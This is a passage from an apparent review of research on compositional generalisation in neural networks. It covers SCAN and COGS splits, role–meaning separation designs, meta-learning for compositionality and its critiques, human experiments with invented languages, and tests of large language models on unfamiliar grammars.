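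The last step is weaker evidence than the others. The invented structures have the form "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is a meaningless connecting word. The logical formula for this phrase differs from the one for "the dog on a deck" only in the connecting word and a label. Moisio and colleagues stress that the different label still makes the structure new to the network, but the training data was very close to the test. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% is more convincing because it rests on ordinary English.

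The remedy also worked less well on a wider range of structures. On SLOG, an extension of COGS with questions and relative clauses, greater diversity and simpler notation together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8% when the researchers diversified the noun phrases.

### Why accuracy can rise with compound divergence

Adding combinations to the training set that the test never uses raises compound divergence, even if the test stays the same. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 for the three kinds of held-out item.

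In a simplified example, half of the combinations in the test commands contain "jump" and never occur in training. The other half, such as "walk left", make up 80% of the combinations in training, in the same proportions as in the test. The compound divergence is then 1 − 0.8^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or 0.48. If invented verbs in the training data reduce the 80% to 8%, the divergence rises to 0.58, even though every "jump" command is exactly as new as before and the network has much more evidence about how verbs behave.

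Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how much compositional generalisation a test requires. They are right about compound divergence on its own. But Keysers and colleagues also required atom divergence to stay close to zero, and in the SCAN variants it rose along with compound divergence, so the variants do not overturn the results on CFQ.

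### Coverage in other tasks

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured how the makeup of a training set affects accuracy. They trained small transformers to apply chains of functions to strings of letters, for example sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels, and tested them on different chains. In the easiest splits, every function was equally common at each place in the chain in both sets. The researchers then skewed the sets in opposite directions, so that a function could be common at the start of training chains but rare there in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as this gap widened, both for networks that gave only the final answer and for networks also trained to write out the result of every step.

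The same study also found that high scores can be misleading, because different chains can compute the same function. Sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter, for example, gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting. Networks that gave only the final answer scored 70% when every test chain had an equivalent in training, but 4% when the researchers kept all such equivalents out of the test.

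Pruthi and colleagues then used random letter substitutions, for which different combinations almost never give the same result. Networks that gave only the final answer scored 0% for chains of two to six functions, while networks that wrote out the steps were almost perfect. The failure depended on the networks' training, since the same basic design could recombine the functions once its training included the intermediate results.

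An and Du found a simpler effect of coverage. Their language has verbs, "twice", "thrice" and the connecting word "then", and their test commands contain five to twelve verbs. Networks trained only on one-verb commands scored 35% to 47%, and networks that had also seen two-verb commands scored 40% to 60%. Adding commands with three or four verbs to the training data helped little. The networks trained only on one-verb commands had never seen "then", so they could not have learned it. They could hardly have got a third of such long commands completely right, so the scores probably include credit for partly correct answers and are not comparable with SCAN accuracies.

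### Separating a word's role from its meaning

Other researchers kept SCAN's data unchanged and built the missing assumption into the network. In *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gave each word two embeddings, one for the action it stands for and one for its role in ordering the actions. A sequence-to-sequence model reads only the role embeddings, and its decoder produces attention maps that determine which word to use at each step. A small separate network then turns that word's other embedding into an action.

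For "jump twice after look", the decoder must point to the fourth word, then twice to the first. The small network turns these choices into LOOK JUMP JUMP. Training on "walk twice after look" teaches the same sequence of choices, and the isolated command "jump" teaches that "jump" means JUMP. The network can then handle the new command if the role embedding of "jump" resembles that of "walk".

To do this, Li and colleagues add random noise to both embeddings during training and penalise large values, which discourages the network from keeping information that does not help with the task. The role embeddings have to show that "jump" is a word to point to, but not which action it names, so training tends to remove the difference between "jump" and "walk" from them. Li and colleagues also remove the connection that feeds the previous action back into the decoder, because it would carry information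 about particular actions into the part that decides their order.

Li and colleagues tested the design on five of the splits already described. They did not compare it with the convolutional network that had reached 69.2% on the jump split a few months earlier.

| Split | Best earlier score in their comparison | Two embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 14.0% | 98.8% |
| "Turn left" | 92.0% | 99.7% |
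| Primitive right | 23.5% | 99.7% |
| Primitive opposite right | 47.6% | 89.3% |
| Primitive around right | 2.5% | 83.2% |

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built a similar network, inspired by evidence that the brain handles grammar and word meaning in partly separate systems. The network computes a word's role from the words on either side of it, without using the word itself, so "jump" in "jump twice" gets the same role as "walk" in "walk twice". The representation of a word's meaning contains no information about its neighbours.

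Over 25 runs, this network averaged 78.4% on the jump split. The median was 91.0%, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. When Russin and colleagues let information about neighbouring words into the meanings, the average dropped to 42.3%, which is good evidence that much of the success came from the separation. The design did not help with longer answers. It scored 15.2% on the length split, slightly below an ordinary GRU with attention.

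### What the designer has to know

The separation suits SCAN because each SCAN word either names an action or specifies how to arrange actions. Most English words do some of both. Li and colleagues took a step towards such words with commands like "push blue metal small cube", where the network has to put the adjectives in a fixed order. Each adjective has a meaning and also belongs to a class (size, colour or material) that determines its position. Their network scored 100% on commands with an adjective that had appeared in training only alongside a fixed set of other words, while an LSTM scored 2.1%. But the task still cleanly separates content from order.

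Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which such a design is guaranteed to generalise compositionally, and checked the proof by computer. Informally, the steps in the network's computation must match the steps of the task, the training data must determine what each intermediate result represents, and each intermediate result must contain no unnecessary information.

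In one small example, a network must decide whether an odd number of its three switches are on. It trains on six of the eight possible settings. It first combines two switches, then combines that result with the third, and noise and a penalty keep the intermediate result simple. The network got the two unseen settings right in all 25 runs. Removing the two-step structure, the noise and penalty, or two of the six training settings reduced accuracy on the unseen settings to 0%, though the network still got all its training examples right.

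The guarantee holds only if every part of the network has received in training each input it will receive in the test, which is close to Geiger and colleagues' condition for a fair task. A network that does not meet Li's requirements may still generalise, but it is not guaranteed to. Someone also has to know the structure of the task before building it into a network. Li regards this as unavoidable and as the main obstacle to using the approach on real problems.

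These designs address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge more directly than a higher score does, because their systematicity comes partly from the architecture, not just from the training examples. But Russin and colleagues compare their own network to a symbolic system, which stores a variable's value separately from the operations on it. A defender of the Classical view could therefore say that the network succeeds by implementing a Classical idea.

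### The same transformer with better settings

Some of the low scores were due to the settings researchers used. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* that transformers had often been tested with settings copied from machine translation. Changing only a few details raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81%. On Hupkes and colleagues' letter-editing language, the score for new combinations rose from 72% to 96% and the score for longer sequences from 50% to 85%.

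Scores also depended on when training stopped. Kim and Linzen stopped training the COGS network when it no longer improved on ordinary sentences, which it soon handled almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Removing only the early stop from their program raised the score from 35% to 65%. Bastings and colleagues had found that stopping early helped on SCAN, so neither policy is always better. Researchers cannot tell which one to choose from accuracy on ordinary validation examples. Three versions of the COGS transformer that differed only in how they scaled their embeddings all scored 100% on ordinary sentences, but 62%, 78% and 80% on new combinations.

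Another detail was how the transformer represents word order. Attention alone ignores order, so designers add information about position. The original transformer numbers positions from the start of the sequence, while relative encoding records how far apart two words are. A network that numbers positions has not been trained on position 40 if its training answers stop at 22, and it can learn to end its answer at particular positions. Csordás and colleagues compared the two methods on SCAN, raising the length of the longest training answer step by step. The table gives the median of five runs on all longer answers.

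| Longest training answer (actions) | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered positions | 0% | 4% | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Relative positions | 20% | 12% | 31% | 61% | 100% |
| Relative positions, all layers sharing their connection strengths | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The last network, trained on answers of up to 26 actions, correctly produced answers of up to 48, so length itself was not the barrier. Its failure at the original cut-off of 22 is consistent with the objection that the length split also withholds combinations such as "walk around left thrice". That phrase produces 24 actions, so with a limit of 24 it could appear in training only as a whole command, while with a limit of 25 or 26 it could also appear next to one or two other actions. Accuracy rose from 12% to 100% as the limit rose from 24 to 26. The network could extend a familiar combination to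 much longer answers, but it could not work out how to combine "around" and "thrice" for itself.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Most of the data sets have no separate validation examples with new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to use the test scores to compare settings. They also point out that methods designed for SCAN had brought only limited gains on other data sets.

### What a rule-follower would not need

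Standard LSTMs and transformers can learn to treat "jump" like "walk" from one example of "jump", without any special parts and with no more data than before. Lake and Baroni's low scores were partly due to SCAN's small vocabulary.

But Lake and Baroni also claimed that networks do not learn a rule from evidence that would be enough for a rule-following learner. Much of that claim still holds after the new results. Three verbs with thousands of examples would have been enough for such a learner, but the networks needed dozens more verbs.

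The networks also needed the examples spread fairly evenly. Patel and colleagues tried a skewed training set in which 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten each, and the rest in only one. Networks trained on it struggled to generalise, though they did well with milder imbalances. With 100 verbs, that skew would give ten well-practised verbs, over three times as many as in the original SCAN, and 90 rarer ones that behave the same way. The rare verbs would further confirm the rule for a learner that had it, but they did little to help the networks. Patel and colleagues concluded that a new verb helps only if it appears in several longer commands.

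Word frequencies in ordinary text are also very uneven, which could make the problem worse outside the laboratory, but a large vocabulary can offset this because even a tenth of several thousand verbs is hundreds. The experiments do not show which effect is larger. Moisio and colleagues add that accuracy usually levels off before 100%, and they do not claim that more diversity would produce human-level generalisation.

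A further experiment by Patel and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on both sides. They trained a transformer on SCAN commands with 50 verbs and 200 examples of each, then continued its training on the original jump split. When they let this second stage change the whole network, it did very poorly on "jump". When they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, it was almost perfect. The frozen parts therefore already contained a procedure that worked for a verb absent from their earlier training, and the network only had to learn where "jump" belonged. Training the whole network on the original commands did not preserve that procedure, even though the procedure fitted those commands too.

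## Can practice on many small languages teach a network to generalise as people do?

In 2018 Lake and Baroni had no data on how people would perform on a test like the jump split. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave people a version with words and rules new to them. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then judged a network that had practised on 100,000 invented languages against those results.

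### How people learned an invented language

The researchers recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants read commands made of invented words and answered each one with a row of coloured circles. Four of the words each stood for one colour, and three were functions that changed what the words around them produced. Each person got a different random pairing of words and meanings. The table shows one version.

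| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | one colour each | "dax": RED |
| fep | show the colour of the word before it three times | "dax fep": RED RED RED |
| blicket | put the second colour between two copies of the first | "wif blicket dax": GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | swap the results of the phrases on either side | "dax kiki lug": BLUE RED |

"Zup" has the same role as "jump" in SCAN. Participants studied it only on its own, but every test command contained it. They learned the functions one at a time, from two examples each, and then saw examples that combined them. The 14 study examples stayed on the screen during the test, so poor memory could not explain the mistakes.

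Participants answered 84.3% of single-function commands correctly and 76.0% of commands that combined functions. They got 72.5% right on the hardest commands, which had six words, three functions and an answer of six circles, while no study example had more than five words or four circles. These figures exclude five people who failed attention checks and 13% of the remaining data, from stages where a participant had not reproduced the study examples. With nobody excluded, overall accuracy was 72.0%.

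Lake and colleagues also trained the best recurrent networks from the SCAN experiments on the same 14 examples for about 700 passes. No network got more than 2.5% of the test commands right.

So people do carry a rule over to a word they have met only in isolation, as Lake and Baroni had assumed. But these participants got roughly one answer in five wrong, whereas Lake and Baroni had expected a rule-following learner to generalise completely or not at all. The comparison with the networks is also uneven, since the participants had used language all their lives and the networks started from random connections. And "zup" was a milder case than "jump". SCAN's training data repeated "jump" many times without a modifier, whereas participants saw only two examples of each function and had little reason to think "zup" was missing from them on purpose.

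### Three biases in people's answers

The mistakes showed clear patterns. In 24.4% of all errors, every word became exactly one circle, as if "fep" and "kiki" were colour words too. Lake and colleagues call this the one-to-one bias. In 23.3% of the errors on commands with "kiki", the two halves were joined without being swapped, so the circles followed the order of the words. They call this iconic concatenation.

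Two further experiments tested whether people bring such assumptions with them. In one, 22 people solved small puzzles that had several reasonable answers. In one puzzle, "dax" meant RED, the only circles on offer were red and blue, and people had to work out what "zup" meant. Eighteen answered with a single blue circle. This third bias, mutual exclusivity, is the tendency to assume that a new word means something new, and psychologists had long observed it in children. The bias weakened when other examples contradicted it and when people had six colours to choose from.

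In the last experiment, 29 people saw no examples and guessed the answers to seven commands, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Seventeen of them gave answers that fitted all three biases perfectly.

The biases mislead people about function words, but they fit most words in this language and in SCAN. A learner who assumes that each word has its own stable meaning can rule out a huge number of possible languages before seeing any evidence. This may partly explain how people learn each function from two examples. An untrained network has no such assumptions, so it might do better if it could acquire some first.

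### How MLC trains a network

Lake and Baroni's method for this is meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a network works through many related tasks, called episodes, so that it gets better at learning the next one. Lake had tried the idea on SCAN in 2019 with a recurrent network that had a separate memory. The 2023 version uses a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, and works as follows:

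1. A program invents a small language with four colour words and three functions. The functions can be odd. In one of the published training languages, "lug" stands between two phrases and produces the second, the first, the second again, and then the first twice.
2. The program writes 14 worked examples in that language, called the support set, and 10 questions. The network never sees the rules.
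3. The network reads one question together with the whole support set, as a single long input, and writes a row of colours.
4. The training algorithm compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the network's connections. The network also has to reproduce the answers in the support set.
5. The program moves on to another language, which uses the same words with different meanings.

The network trained on 100,000 such languages, going through the full set 50 times. "Dax" might mean RED in one language, BLUE in the next and "repeat the last phrase" in a third. Storing a fixed meaning for "dax" in its connections therefore didn't help, and the network could do well only by working out the meanings from each language's support set.

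At test time, the researchers freeze the network's connections and give it a support set from a language it has never practised. It can learn about the new language only by reading those examples.

### A small episode

The language from the human experiment can serve as a test episode. Lake and Baroni kept it out of the training set, along with every version of it that merely swaps words or colours. A shortened support set might contain these examples:

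| Support example | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|
| dax: RED; wif: GREEN; lug: BLUE; zup: YELLOW | the four colours |
| dax fep: RED RED RED | "fep" triples the word before it |
| wif blicket dax: GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki lug: BLUE RED | "kiki" swaps its two sides |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug: BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | "kiki" applies last |

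The last example shows the order of the steps. If "blicket" applied last, it would put GREEN on both sides of the result of "dax kiki lug", giving GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The real answer begins with BLUE, so "kiki" must apply last, putting the result of "lug" before the result of "wif blicket dax".

Suppose the question is "zup blicket lug kiki dax fep". The part before "kiki" gives YELLOW BLUE YELLOW, and the part after it gives RED RED RED. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW BLUE YELLOW. "Zup" appears in the support set only by itself, and no example is as long as this question or its answer.

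### MLC's scores against people's

Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times. In the most systematic run, the network's most likely answers were correct for all ten questions that people had been asked. The same transformer, trained without meta-learning on only the 14 examples, got none right in any of ten attempts.

People's answers vary, so for a closer comparison Lake and Baroni also drew the network's answers at random, using the probabilities it gave each one. They collected no new data from people for this task, so the human figures come from the 2019 experiment, with both kinds of command combined.

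| | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One-to-one translations, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Unswapped halves, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's accuracy is similar to people's partly because of how it was trained. In this version of MLC, Lake and Baroni gave deliberately wrong answers to 20% of the training questions, to match people's error rate. Each wrong answer was equally likely to be a one-to-one translation or to come from a rule with its arguments possibly reversed. This procedure would make about half of the errors one-to-one translations. The network's share was 56.3%, which is closer to half than to the quarter seen in people.

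Lake and Baroni also compared models by how probable each made the answers that people gave. On the task with examples, MLC did much better than a version trained only on correct answers, and tied with a hand-written program that contains the right rules and makes the same kinds of mistake as people. On the task in which people guessed without examples, MLC learned from the answers of 23 or 24 participants and predicted those of the others far better than the program did, because it could learn habits that nobody had written into it.

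### MLC on SCAN and COGS

SCAN has only one language, so Lake and Baroni made many from it. In most training episodes they randomly shuffled the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and did the same with the six actions. Words such as "twice" and "after" kept their meanings. Each question came with ten support examples, all from the ordinary training commands. They shuffled nothing at test, and on the jump split one support example was always "jump" with its answer JUMP.

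The table gives accuracy over five runs for the same transformer with and without this practice.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump split | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, the 18 tests with new words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The gain on "around right" partly reflects a weak baseline, since Chaabouni and colleagues had reached 97.6% with an ordinary transformer in its best settings. The gain on the jump split is very large whichever baseline is used. Shuffling removes the cause of the difficulty there, because when "jump" takes the place of "walk" in an episode, the network sees it with "twice" and "around left" and gets practice writing JUMP next to other actions.

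However, the researchers had to decide which words to shuffle. Shuffling "jump" and "walk" together indicates that they may be the same kind of word, which the jump split leaves open. For COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled words within classes such as common nouns and infinitives. They argue that a learner could plausibly discover such classes from how words are distributed in text, but MLC did not have to discover them.

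The network got every test command wrong on SCAN's length split, and it failed completely on the three COGS tests that require new sentence structures. Shuffling the meanings of words does not make answers longer or create new structures, so the network had no practice with either. Lake and Baroni classify these as tests of productivity, which they consider largely distinct from systematicity.

According to Lake and Baroni, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) succeeds when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the practised ones, even if its questions look nothing like its support examples. They say that it does not enable a standard network to handle kinds of episode it has not practised, and that the network cannot produce a symbol that was absent from its training. With these limits stated, they conclude that they have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

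### The same language with other questions

Their perfect score came from ten questions. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the language and the 14 support examples but generated 100 other questions at random. They used the released model that had been trained only on correct answers, not to imitate human errors, and tested it on each question with every pairing of words and colours.

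The model answered 51 of the questions correctly under every pairing, 24 under some, and 25 under none. Chance errors can't easily explain the 25 it never got right, so the model must have missed something about those questions themselves.

One of the failures differs from a question in the original test by a single word. In the notation of the table above, the model could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often failed on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". It gave the intended answer to the second question under 46% of the pairings, or 70% if answers that apply "blicket" last are also accepted.

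The model's accuracy depended on the choice of colour, which should make no difference. When the word that had appeared only on its own stood for yellow, the model was right 16% of the time, compared with 62% for green. Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the support examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order, the model's accuracy on the intended answer rose from 46% to 64%, though it was still only 41% for yellow. The improvement supported Lake's suggestion, but it also showed that the model was sensitive to the order of the examples, which carries no information about the language either.

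Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the network on different rules. In training, every function had produced between two and eight colours when applied to single words. The network could learn a word that means "repeat twice" or "repeat five times", but not "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". It could not even copy such examples from the support set. Lake and Baroni had conceded this kind of limit, but the network also had trouble within the range it had practised. When they retrained it on languages without any functions of length four, it could not reliably handle "repeat four times", although it had practised with three and five.

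Goodale and Mascarenhas also doubt that MLC is learning to learn. In a better-known kind of meta-learning, practice only gives the network a good starting point, and the network keeps adjusting its connections on each new task, so it can take on new vocabulary. An MLC network's connections don't change after training, so its vocabulary stays fixed at eight words and six colours, and Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the method as pretraining followed by a test. Irie and Lake see the fixed connections as an advantage. They argue that the better-known method learns only the starting values, while a network that reads its examples as a sequence learns the whole learning procedure and often performs better.

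### How new were the test languages?

Lake and Baroni set aside 200 languages to check progress during training. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the functions in these languages with those in the training languages, ignoring the particular words and colours. For 179 of the 200, the network had already practised with the same combination of functions. It could therefore score well on those 179 by recognising a familiar pattern and filling in the new words.

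The model nevertheless did badly on a few languages. In the worst, it got only 41% of the answers right, mainly because it treated a word meaning "twice" as "thrice". The support set had only one example with that word, and that example also contained the word for "thrice". It showed six circles for a colour tripled and then doubled. If both words had meant "thrice", there would have been nine. Woydt and colleagues argue that a network which answers in one go cannot make this check, and that meta-learning systems should form rules, test them against the examples and correct them.

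Some errors were to be expected in the 41% result, because Woydt and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model that had practised on 20% wrong ones. But Willkomm and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, repeated the measurement with five models, and all of them scored between 37% and 42% on this language, including the one trained only on correct answers.

### Longer questions within the practised range

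Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the transformer and tested it alongside Lake and Baroni's three released models. The copy correctly answered 95.2% of the questions in the 200 test languages. Most of those questions were easy. In training, 69.3% of questions had two to four words, and 76.5% used at most one function. The copy scored 74.0% on questions whose main function, like "kiki", joins two phrases of any length.

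They then varied one property at a time. The network had practised on questions and answers of up to eight symbols. As the questions grew from two words to eight, its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, even though it still reproduced the support examples almost perfectly. A recurrent network trained in the same way fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Accuracy also fell when the language and the support set stayed the same and only the questions changed.

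The transformer's accuracy depended on how a question's words were divided as well as on how many there were. Some seven-word questions used a function that swaps its two sides. The swapping rule is the same however long each side is, but the transformer got 74% to 78% of these questions right when one side was a single word and 36% to 51% right when both sides had several words.

More examples did not always help either. Willkomm and colleagues trained one network with 15 support examples per language and then tested it with more. Its accuracy dropped from 88% with 25 examples to 41% with 40. Extra examples also lengthen the input, so it is unclear whether the drop came from the number of examples or the length of the text.

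### The chain of two rules

Their most telling experiment uses two functions. "Kiki" swaps the items on its two sides, and "tufa" keeps them in order. The support set shows each function alone and the two together, which makes clear that "kiki" applies last.

In the question "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup", "wif tufa lug" gives GREEN BLUE. The two uses of "kiki" reverse the order of the three pieces, so the answer is YELLOW, then GREEN BLUE, then RED. The question has seven words and the answer has four colours, and both lengths are within the practised range.

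The transformer answered every question with this arrangement incorrectly. In 80.5% of cases it gave the answer that would be correct if "tufa" were another "kiki", here YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. When the functions swapped roles, so that the order-keeping function occurred twice and applied last, it got 2.6% right.

Length cannot explain the failure, because the transformer answered every question with three uses of "kiki" correctly. It had also learned the two functions. Willkomm and colleagues split the long questions into an inner part and an outer step, and asked about each separately with the same support set. In the example, the inner part could be "dax kiki wif tufa lug" and the outer step "wif lug dax kiki zup". The transformer answered the parts correctly in 98.8% and 100% of cases, so it could do each step but could not combine them. The model that Lake and Baroni released after training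 it only on correct answers showed the same pattern, so learning to imitate human mistakes did not cause the failure.

### What Lake and Baroni had already conceded

The condition that a new episode must resemble the practised ones covers some of these failures but not others. The table gives results for Willkomm and colleagues' transformer, but the range for altered functions also includes results for their recurrent network.

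| Test | Accuracy | Within the practised range? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of more than eight colours | almost 0% | No |
| Questions of nine words | 16.3% | No |
| Functions with a new word position, a third argument or an ignored one | 13–45% | No |
| Questions of eight words | 64.5% | Yes |
| Swapping two phrases of several words each | 36–51% | Yes |
| The chain "kiki", "tufa", "kiki" | 0% | Yes |

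The first three rows add detail to a limit that Lake and Baroni had stated and that the failure on SCAN's length split had already shown. The last three are new. Of these, the chain is the most serious because it tests systematicity as Lake and Baroni define it.

A defender of MLC could still argue that the network had too little practice, because long questions and chains of three functions were within the practised range but rare in training. A larger share of them might raise the scores. Willkomm and colleagues answer that this would add one more practised structure without enabling the network to derive the next. Both claims are predictions, and nobody has yet reported the experiment that would decide between them, which is to train on a wider range of languages and see whether the failure disappears or moves to longer chains.

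MLC's ability to generalise seems to depend on practice with combinations. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends MLC from invented words to abstract spatial reasoning. Willkomm and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on three-step problems fell from 87% to 21% when its training no longer demonstrated two-step ones.

In a control experiment, Willkomm and colleagues combined a familiar kind of function with output patterns it had not been paired with in training. The transformer got 95% of these questions right, about the same as for familiar pairings. So it can learn functions that are new in this limited sense. This fits Lake and Baroni's report that their best model had inferred rules absent from its training. But the transformer failed when a function changed one of the features that all the practised functions shared.

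### Incentives, practice and people

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, give the broadest defence of the approach. They argue that standard training rewards accuracy on the training examples, which a network can achieve in many ways, and never rewards producing new combinations of known parts. In their view, researchers who test for new combinations have underestimated what networks can do, because the training neither rewarded that skill nor let the network practise it. Meta-learning makes the desired behaviour part of the training goal. Irie and Lake apply the same argument to a network's tendency to forget old tasks when it learns new ones, to learning from a few examples and to reasoning in several steps.

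This is a good explanation of the jump split, where the same transformer went from under 1% to over 99%, but it does less to answer the critics. Irie and Lake accept that meta-learning is still limited to what networks can do on familiar kinds of problem, and that someone usually has to design the episodes by hand. They suggest that transferring the skill between kinds of problem may require larger networks that practise on more varied problems, and call this an open challenge. The chain of two rules is harder for them to explain, because the network had both the incentive and some practice there.

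Lake and Baroni did not intend MLC as a model of how children learn, and they say that its stream of artificial grammars does not realistically represent a child's experience. They do find it plausible that children get better at compositional generalisation through use, since pre-school children seem to combine functions in ways that infants do not. Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model that had trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has.

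Nobody has tested people on the questions the networks failed. The human data for the task with examples come from 25 people answering ten questions about one language, and their accuracy also fell as the commands became more complex. People might share some of the networks' failures. When the support examples implied that a word stood for two colours, Willkomm and colleagues' networks still gave only one colour for the word on its own, and people who tend to match each word with one colour might do the same. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not share the failures they found, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can learn "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" but not "repeat four times". Willkomm and colleagues hold that their results refute the claim that MLC guarantees systematic behaviour, but they leave open whether people given the same chain of two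 rules would make the same mistakes.

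## How do large language models do on these tests?

An MLC network learns each new language from the examples in its input while its connections stay fixed. A large language model does something similar when a user puts examples or instructions into its prompt, the text it reads before answering. But an MLC network practises on 100,000 small languages written for it, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous body of ordinary text. The best of these models now solve some problems that human experts cannot. Yet in November *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) still described language models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

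### Languages that no training text contains

SCAN in its original form is a poor test of these models because it has been public since 2017. Their training text may include its commands and answers, or papers that explain its grammar, a problem researchers call data contamination. Removing SCAN from the training text would not be enough, because ordinary English contains phrases like "jump twice", so a model may already have seen the combinations that a split is meant to withhold. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this second problem combination leakage.

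One remedy is to invent a language for the test. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages in plain English and gave no sample sentences. The rules conflicted with familiar text, so a model that only reproduced common word patterns would tend to get them wrong. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen with and without written reasoning before its answer. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but the researchers mainly looked for shifts in the direction that a rule predicts. Their results therefore show that these models can follow an unfamiliar rule, but not that they do so reliably.

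*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models' reliability with randomly generated grammars. The prompt lists a grammar's rules and one string of symbols, and the model has to decide whether the rules can produce the string. For example, if the rules are that S becomes A B, A becomes A A or *x*, and B becomes *y*, then starting from S they can produce *x x y* but not *y x*. The test's grammars had up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and its strings had up to 50 symbols.

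In April and May 2025, Petty and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 models, along with smaller models with public weights. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, on the larger grammars. Standard methods need work proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so a string five times as long and a grammar ten times as large take 1,250 times as much work. The models did not lengthen their reasoning to match. On hard cases they often wrote less and switched from working through the rules to guessing.

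This failure differs from that of the SCAN networks on "jump". The models' success on small grammars suggests that they understood the task but lacked the ability, or the tendency, to carry out a long procedure. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the sizes at which o3 failed are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Linguistics Olympiad problems, in which contestants work out the rules of a little-known language from a few examples, are another test. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja and colleagues disguised the spelling in these problems without changing the logic of their solutions. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, dropped from a score of about 0.59 to 0.48. Some of the original score therefore probably came from recognising the language or the problem, although unfamiliar spelling may also make a puzzle harder to process.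 In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, the blogger yongzx found that GPT-5 Pro did not do well on these problems without web access, despite its strength in mathematics. With web access it could solve nearly all of them, but it could also look for published solutions.

### Stating a rule and applying it

Testing models on a new language reduces the risk of contamination, but a correct answer still doesn't show which rule produced it. Xu and colleagues therefore asked models to write the rule as a computer program. In their task, a string of four letters determines a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and each letter controls four cells. Each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 strings. The models saw all 16 with their grids, so there were no held-out answers that could leak and distort the results.

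A program scores 100 if it handles each letter separately and makes no mistakes, and each error lowers the score. It scores 0 if it is no more compact than a list of all 16 answers. The table shows average scores for four arrangements of the cells that a letter controls.

| Model | A row | A square block | A column | Scattered cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
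| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four arrangements are equally compositional, since each letter always controls four cells independently of the others. The models found this structure easily only when a letter's cells stood next to each other in the text. For scattered cells, o3-mini wrote programs that were almost always correct but essentially listed the 16 examples. The score does not show whether a model was unable to find the rule, since it may have written the list because that was the safest way to reproduce the data. These models date from early 2025 or before.

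An earlier experiment tested finding a rule separately from applying it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used languages modelled on the one with "dax", "fep" and "kiki" that Lake and colleagues had taught to people. Given 14 examples, GPT-4 answered 61.7% of the new questions correctly but never got every question about a language right. Qiu and colleagues then asked it to write a grammar, and let it revise the grammar up to twice after feedback on the examples it got wrong. Using the final grammars, an ordinary parsing program answered 98.2% of the questions correctly and got every answer right for 95% of the languages.

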